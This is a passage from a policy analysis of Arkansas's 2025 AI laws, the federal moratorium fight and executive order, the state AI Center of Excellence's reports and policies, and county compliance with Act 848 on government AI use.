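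Federal copyright probably gives the designer no claim, because it protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), a federal court upheld the refusal to register an image generated entirely by AI. Arkansas Emerging Issues' *Content Ownership Rights in the AI Era* discusses the case alongside Act 927. The applicant had named the machine as the author, so the court did not have to decide whether writing a prompt can make someone an author. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally cannot. If the designer had reworked the image by hand, she could hold copyright in her own additions, since the law requires very little creativity.

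Under Act 927, however, the designer owns the image. Ownership could help her in a dispute with the company behind the image generator or with a client who claims the poster. It gives her something to sell and gives a buyer some assurance that she was entitled to sell it. It might also help if someone took the file from her computer before she published it. But the act doesn't expressly give owners a right to stop others from copying, which she needs against the T-shirt company.

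If an Arkansas court read a right to stop copying into the word "owner," federal law would probably displace it. Section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides state rights equivalent to copyright in works within copyright's subject matter. A right to stop copying is clearly equivalent, but it is less clear whether an image with no human author falls within that subject matter. The designer would argue that it does not, because the Act refers to "works of authorship," so states may protect it. The T-shirt company would reply that pictures are a typical subject of copyright and that Congress left some unprotected so that anyone could use them. Many courts have accepted similar reasoning about other uncopyrightable material, such as facts.

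In *Goldstein v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court let a state punish the copying of sound recordings that federal copyright did not then protect. But in *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), it struck down a Florida law against copying unpatented boat hulls, because the law interfered with the federal choice to leave unpatented designs free to copy. The poster seems closer to the boat hull, since the Copyright Act already covers pictures and sets the conditions for protecting them. Act 927 is therefore more likely to survive as a rule for settling ownership between people who deal with each other than as a substitute for copyright.

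### How Sanders and her office described the laws

In their letter, the Republican governors (2025) described three achievements in Arkansas. The first was "basic copyright guidelines for generative AI." This must refer to Act 927, but the act creates no copyright and could not, because copyright is a matter of federal law. The governor's office described it more accurately as "basic AI intellectual property protections" in *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress to Remove AI Regulatory Moratorium*. The second was protecting people from "the nonconsensual use of their likeness," but Act 159 does this only for commercial uses.

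The third was that Arkansas had prohibited sexually explicit AI images "of real people - especially children." Act 827 fits that description for adults. Act 977 is about children, and its main addition is to cover images even if they don't show a real child. The press release on the letter lists Acts 927, 159 and 977, but not Act 827. The Arkansas Governor's Office named the same three after the Senate vote and said they "can go into effect."

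Because of the omission, readers miss Act 827, the law that best supported Sanders's case. It protects real people from a common abuse of AI, and it allows suits against developers, which the moratorium was more likely to stop than anything else in the four acts.

### Would the moratorium have stopped them?

Whether the moratorium would have blocked a provision of Arkansas's laws depends on whether that provision regulates AI systems or only what people do with them, and on which exceptions the moratorium's text included at the time. The table assumes that the moratorium would have applied to Arkansas.

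| Provision | House text (22 May) | Senate text (5 June) | Five-year deal (29 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 977: crimes | Enforceable | Uncertain | Probably enforceable |
| Act 827: crime | Enforceable | Probably enforceable | Probably enforceable |
| Act 827: civil suits against whoever made the deepfake | Probably enforceable | Probably enforceable | Probably enforceable |
| Act 827: civil suits against AI companies | Probably blocked | Probably blocked | Probably blocked |
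| Act 159: civil suits | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably enforceable |
| Act 927: ownership rules (civil) | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The House text exempted any provision with a criminal penalty, so it would not have blocked the crimes in Act 827 or Act 977. The 5 June text dropped that exemption. Act 827's crime would probably still have survived, because it never mentions AI and covers images made "using technology," including ordinary photo-editing software. Act 977 does mention AI, but only as an example of how someone might make a forbidden image, and it punishes people who handle the images. A prosecutor could have argued that it is a general law on child abuse images, but a defendant would have answered that legislators wrote the amendment specifically for AI.

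Haykel (2025) found the same problem in Tennessee's ELVIS Act in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation. Haykel rated the law as possibly void and thought the outcome could depend on whether a court looked only at the new AI provisions or at the whole statute they amended. Cruz, however, said the Senate text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act," as quoted in Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025).

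Act 159 had a better chance than Tennessee's ELVIS Act of surviving any version of the moratorium. Tennessee's law also targets companies that supply tools made mainly for copying people's voices or likenesses, while Arkansas's only adds AI to a list that already included photography and videotape. This difference matters most under the five-year deal, which tested whether a law placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock expected companies to use this test against laws on child abuse images too, but Act 977 would have been fairly easy to defend, since its burden falls mostly on people who trade or keep the images and it exempts companies' safety testing.

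The moratorium was much more likely to block Act 827's suits against AI companies. These suits hold the supplier of an image tool liable for what the tool produces, and both the House text and the 5 June text listed "civil liability" among the requirements that states could not place on AI systems. Haykel found that the House text would have spared the crime in a Virginia law on fraudulent and defamatory deepfakes, but that both texts might have voided the law's civil suits. The ban applies more clearly to Act 827 than to Virginia's law, because the attorney general's suits under Act 827 single out prompt-based image tools.

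Act 927 is the hardest of these laws to classify under the moratorium. It deals only with generative AI but imposes no duties on AI companies. Arkansas could have argued that clear ownership encourages people to use AI, which would bring the act under the exception for laws that facilitate it. The rule that transfers a trained model from one party to another looks more like regulation. Because the act has no penalty for the state to enforce, the ban would have mattered mainly in private lawsuits over ownership.

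#### The claim about child abuse images

Sanders's most serious claim was that the moratorium would have prevented Arkansas, for a decade, from banning AI-generated child abuse images. That was wrong under the House text and arguable under the 5 June text.

By the time she made it on 26 June, Cruz had revised the text again. According to the Center for American Progress, the new version applied only to a state "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" after the bill became law. On Cruz's reading, Arkansas could have refused the new money and enforced Act 977, but his critics thought refusing might have put the state's existing broadband grant at risk. The deal of 29 June would then have cut the pause to five years.

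Even the worst reading of the moratorium would not have made these images legal in Arkansas. Federal law has banned images indistinguishable from those of a real minor since 2003, and the moratorium would not have affected federal prosecutors. Arkansas's older offenses would still have covered images that used a real child's picture. The realistic danger was that defendants would have used the moratorium to contest state prosecutions, causing delays and some dismissals. That was a good reason to fix the text, but a smaller harm than the one Sanders described.

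The moratorium's opponents also overstated its effect on Arkansas. Cantwell's statement against the five-year deal, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, listed a 1981 Arkansas law against automated telemarketing calls among the laws the deal would override. But a machine that dials numbers and plays a tape is hard to fit into even the ban's broad definition of an automated decision system. The governors' best example was Utah's AI disclosure law, which Haykel rated as likely void because it puts duties directly on businesses that use generative AI.

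### The December 2025 order

The December 2025 order did not suspend any Arkansas law, and Arkansas can enforce all four acts unless a court stops it.

The order directs the commerce secretary to look for laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs or that force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution, according to Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025) in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*. None of the four acts fits either description well. A filter against fake nude images changes a model's outputs, but the images it blocks aren't truthful.

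Act 977 is the safest of the four, because Sacks said the administration would not go after child safety laws. The same protection could apply to Act 827, but only when the victim is a child. Hayes and colleagues point out that the order does not explain how it treats general state laws on subjects such as intellectual property, so Act 159's status is unclear. Act 927 requires so little of AI companies that the federal government would gain almost nothing by challenging it. If the administration did challenge an Arkansas law, the most likely target would be the part of Act 827 that allows suits against developers, because those suits could force a company to change a product it sells nationwide.

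## The Center of Excellence and the use of AI in Arkansas government

The four acts deal mostly with how private individuals and companies use AI. Before any of them passed, Sanders asked a working group how state agencies should use it. The Arkansas AI and Analytics Center of Excellence began in June 2024 as a subcommittee of the Data and Transparency Panel, which oversees how state agencies manage and share data. Robert McGough, the state's chief data officer, chaired both bodies.

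The Center of Excellence's job was to "study, assess, and provide recommendations" on AI in state government, according to the Arkansas Governor's Office's *Governor Sanders Launches AI Working Group* (2024). It could only advise, with no power over companies and no authority to give orders to agencies. Sanders set it up to meet monthly for one year, unless she extended it or ended it sooner.

The Center's initial report lists 20 members. Twelve were state officials, including the chief privacy officer, the chief information security officer and staff from the health and corrections departments and the attorney general's office. Four were legislators, two were university professors, one worked for the state chamber of commerce and one was an AI trainer and consultant. No member came from a legal aid or civil liberties group, although both of the Center's first projects concerned people with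 a lot to lose from a wrong decision.

### The two pilot projects

Those projects were a pilot on unemployment insurance fraud for the Division of Workforce Services and one on repeat offending for the Department of Corrections. The governor's office announced that both had suitable data and secured funding. In the founding proposal, *Establishment of the Arkansas AI and Analytics Center of Excellence*, the Arkansas Department of Transformation and Shared Services had also included a third pilot, on a workforce platform, and promised quarterly progress reports.

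The state appears to have published no results from either pilot, so there are no public figures on how much fraud such a system caught in Arkansas, what it cost or how many honest claimants it flagged. It isn't clear that either pilot ever ran. In its initial report, the Center still planned to launch them within nine months, but the report did not explicitly name the projects, according to Government Technology's *Arkansas Working Group Calls for Creating C-Level AI Post*. By September 2025 the Center said only that AI "could" help detect fraud, and it no longer mentioned repeat offending. The following month its members were still discussing "next steps for pilot projects" at a conference in Little Rock, according to the Arkansas Office of State Technology's *OST Newsletter* (2025).

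### The three reports

The Arkansas AI and Analytics Center of Excellence's *Initial Report* (2024) was due by 15 December 2024. One copy is dated 6 December 2024, and another with the same text is dated 7 February 2025. Sanders received the report on the later date, according to the Arkansas Department of Shared Administrative Services' *Governor Sanders Receives Report from Arkansas AI and Analytics Center of Excellence* (2025).

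The Center's six recommendations were rules on sensitive data, laws against harmful uses of AI, a chief AI officer, a secure computing system for agencies to share, training for state employees and education for AI-related jobs. Sanders signed Act 159 eighteen days after receiving the report, but the Center had not proposed any particular statute, so it probably had little influence on the wording of the 2025 laws.

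The report also set out nine principles, which the Center called guardrails. Two of them were that AI systems must disclose their use in decisions that directly affect individuals and that people must oversee critical decisions. The Center did not classify systems by risk, say who would have to approve them, or estimate costs or savings.

The other two reports are dated September 2025. The Center finished its work that fall and sent its recommendations to the governor's office. Sanders released both reports to the public on 13 February 2026, according to *Prof. Nitin Agarwal Featured in Arkansas Democrat-Gazette*, a notice from COSMOS, the research center of one of the members.

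#### Government effectiveness

The Arkansas AI and Analytics Center of Excellence's *AI in Arkansas Government Effectiveness* (2025) mostly lists possible uses of AI. The Center recommended AI assistants to draft letters and summarize case files, software to manage the state's vehicles, buildings and purchasing, and a single website where residents could reach every state service. It also recommended that agencies look for unusual patterns in Medicaid, food assistance, unemployment claims and tax returns.

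The Center estimated that better operations could save "millions of taxpayer dollars," but published no calculation and no figure for the software's cost. Its best financial argument was about food assistance (SNAP). From fiscal year 2028, states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more must pay between 5 and 15 percent of benefit costs, and Arkansas's rate in 2024 was 9.56 percent. That rule comes from the same budget bill that once contained the moratorium. Arkansas could owe a large amount, but the error rate includes underpayments and honest mistakes as well as fraud. Software that only searches for fraud would miss much of the problem, so the Center's suggestion of helping caseworkers avoid manual errors looks more useful.

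#### Safety, security and trust

The second report, the Arkansas AI and Analytics Center of Excellence's *AI in Arkansas Safety, Security, & Trust Report* (2025), did more to shape policy. To assess risk, the Center chose the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system. The framework does not sort systems into low-risk and high-risk classes, and the Center added no classes. A program that drafts letters would therefore go through the same kind of assessment as one that flags fraud, and someone would have to judge in each case how much risk was acceptable.

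The Center proposed that the Office of State Technology approve AI systems through the Technology Investment Justification, the office's existing review of technology purchases. It also recommended a joint cybersecurity program with the Arkansas National Guard, AI training for all state employees and a public inventory of every AI tool in use. It did not estimate the cost of these proposals. Some of the federal policy it cited in support was out of date, including a 2023 executive order by President Biden that President Trump had revoked in January 2025.

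The state has been slow to produce the inventory. The Center said in its initial report that it planned to create one, and recommended one again in September 2025. In spring 2026 the task became a duty of the chief AI officer, a post the state was still trying to fill, as DeShong reported in *Arkansas Seeks Its First Chief AI Officer to Guide Strategy*. Until the state publishes an inventory, residents have no easy way to learn which agencies use AI on their cases.

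### What became binding

The main statute on government use of AI is the Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 848 of the Regular Session* (2025), which Sanders signed on 17 April 2025. Its sponsors were Representative Meeks and Senator Jane English, a member of the Center. The act covers every public entity, a term that includes state agencies, counties, cities, school districts and public colleges. Each one must:

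- write a policy defining how its staff may use AI and automated decision tools;
- require in that policy that an authorized employee or designee make "any final decision," whatever the AI recommends;
- develop training on the policy for all its employees;
- create a disciplinary procedure for violations.

The public can ask to see the policies of state agencies and public colleges, and the Department of Education writes the policies for public schools.

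Act 848 sets no deadline for writing a policy and no penalty for failing to write one, and it puts no agency in charge of checking. The act's requirement that a person make the final decision takes effect through the policy, so although a county without one has broken the law, its employees have no written rule requiring them to make that decision themselves.

On Cantwell's reading, the House moratorium would have stopped Arkansas from enforcing Act 848 against agencies that bought commercial AI products, while the federal law proposed in the December 2025 order would not apply to states' own use of AI.

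The Arkansas Office of State Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets detailed rules for the executive branch. It took effect on 24 February, eleven days after Sanders released the reports, and follows the Center's draft almost word for word. It requires a risk assessment and the office's approval for every AI system, and a final human review of decisions that materially affect people. Employees who break the rules can lose their jobs, and vendors can lose their contracts.

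Two days later, the Arkansas Office of State Technology issued its *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which cites Acts 159, 827, 848 and 927. It bans putting personal data into unapproved AI tools and using AI to track people without explicit legal authority. Under the policy, the department that runs the office "may" also set up a team to classify AI systems by risk. If it does, Arkansas will have the risk classes that the Center left out, but the policy doesn't define them.

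### An example: a flagged unemployment claim

Suppose the Division of Workforce Services wants to spend $400,000 on software that scores unemployment claims for signs of fraud. The approval steps come from the two policies and from the Arkansas Office of State Technology's *Understanding the Technology Investment Justification (TIJ) Process*:

1. The division assesses the software's risks and its likely effects on claimants, using the NIST framework.
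2. It submits its request to the Office of State Technology. If the project is not in the division's two-year technology plan, it must also amend the plan.
3. The state's cybersecurity office, its technology architecture team and its data team review the request in turn, and project managers present it to an executive team. The office aims to finish in 15 business days, not counting time spent waiting for missing documents. A project costing $1 million or more also needs approval from a separate governance team.
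4. Because the software would read Social Security numbers and wage records, the division needs permission to put personal data into it.
5. Once the software is running, the division regularly tests it for bias and accuracy and sends the results to the cybersecurity office.

Suppose the software flags a laid-off warehouse worker's claim because her husband, who lost his job at the same warehouse, filed a claim with the same bank account. The state cannot decide her claim on the flag alone. An employee has to review it, following a documented procedure, and the system must log the decision. If the employee notices the shared surname and address, the worker should get her money.

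The rules protect her less well in the meantime. The Center wanted alerts that stop fraudulent payments "before they occur," which could mean holding her payment as soon as the software flags it. Act 848 requires a person to make the final decision, and a temporary hold is arguably not final. The state policy is broader, because it covers decisions that materially affect people, as three weeks without income does. But it requires only a "final" human review, with no deadline, so the division could argue that a review three weeks later is enough.

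The employee might also just agree with the software. Neither Act 848 nor the policies require the reviewer to look at evidence beyond the score or to explain a decision to follow it. Arkansas has already had trouble with an automated system that kept people in the process. In 2016 its Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled Medicaid recipients received. Nurses still assessed each recipient, but some lost many hours of care. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state supreme court upheld a temporary order against the system because the department had probably not given the public proper notice of the change, as required by rules for making regulations that were not specific to AI.

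The warehouse worker may never learn that software flagged her. The Center's first report would have required disclosure in decisions that directly affect someone. The binding policy requires the state to disclose an AI system's purpose and logic "where practicable," but does not require notice to each claimant. The Arkansas Office of State Technology's *DOs & DON'Ts for using AI at work* tells employees to make it clear when they have used AI-generated content or data in their work. That guidance is for staff and a claimant cannot enforce it, though the worker has a right to a hearing under unemployment law.

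The same guidance tells employees never to enter sensitive data into "any AI system." Taken literally, that would rule out the fraud software, which the policy allows with approval. The acceptable use policy also requires a review of every new AI tool "regardless of the cost," but Act 480 of 2025 exempts some purchases of up to $20,000 if the product is already on an approved list. An office policy can't override a statute, so the exemption probably stands, leaving whatever review the product had before it was listed as the main check.

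### Whether counties have complied

The most useful evidence on how Act 848 works in practice is *An Analysis of County Government Implementation of Arkansas Act 848 of 2025* (2026), a short study by Braden Carr, an intern at the University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture's Public Policy Center. Carr picked 20 of the state's 75 counties at random and searched the agendas, minutes and ordinances of their quorum courts (county legislatures). Carr also contacted county attorneys and the Association of Arkansas Counties, which had drafted a model policy.

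By April 2026, eight months after the act took effect, only one of the 20 counties, Benton County, had adopted an AI policy. It had copied the association's model policy into an update of its personnel rules.

A sample of 20 is small, and a search of public records could miss a policy that a county adopted some other way. Even so, if the sample was random, it's unlikely that more than about a fifth of Arkansas's counties had complied. At least one county outside the sample, Saline County, had started early. Its quorum court had an emergency ordinance to meet the act's requirements on an agenda in 2025, according to the local news site MySaline.

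Carr suggested two explanations: the law was new, and counties lacked the capacity to carry it out. Most of the county attorneys did not reply. One who replied knew about the requirement but said the county had been busy with other issues and would adopt the association's model soon. Two counties in the sample had no website, which supports the point about capacity. But Pulaski County, the state's largest and home to Little Rock, had no policy either, and copying a model ordinance takes little technical skill. The lack of a deadline or penalty probably matters more, because it gives busy county attorneys little reason to put Act 848 first.

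Some local governments have acted since then. In August 2026 the quorum court of Clark County, one of the 19 without a policy, unanimously adopted the association's model, according to *Clark County sets policy on AI in workplace* (Phelps, 2026). Employees there may use AI to draft non-confidential documents and summarize public information, but not to decide who is eligible for a service. The vote followed what Phelps called an "AI mishap" in the city of Benton, which is not in Benton County. Texarkana's board took up its first AI policy only in July 2026, according to *Texarkana, Arkansas board to vote on $2.9 million in street projects* (Walsh, 2026).

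This record weakens any claim that states already govern their own use of AI well. Arkansas's executive branch had no statewide AI policy until more than six months after Act 848 took effect. Other states have struggled too. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports that NASCIO, which had joined the 2025 campaign against preemption, found in November 2026 that many state AI leaders lacked staff, funding and authority.

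The county study has less to do with the laws Sanders cited against the moratorium. A prosecutor can charge someone under Act 977 even if the county has no policy on chatbots in the clerk's office. The moratorium also would not have made counties more careful, since it contained no rules for government offices that use AI.
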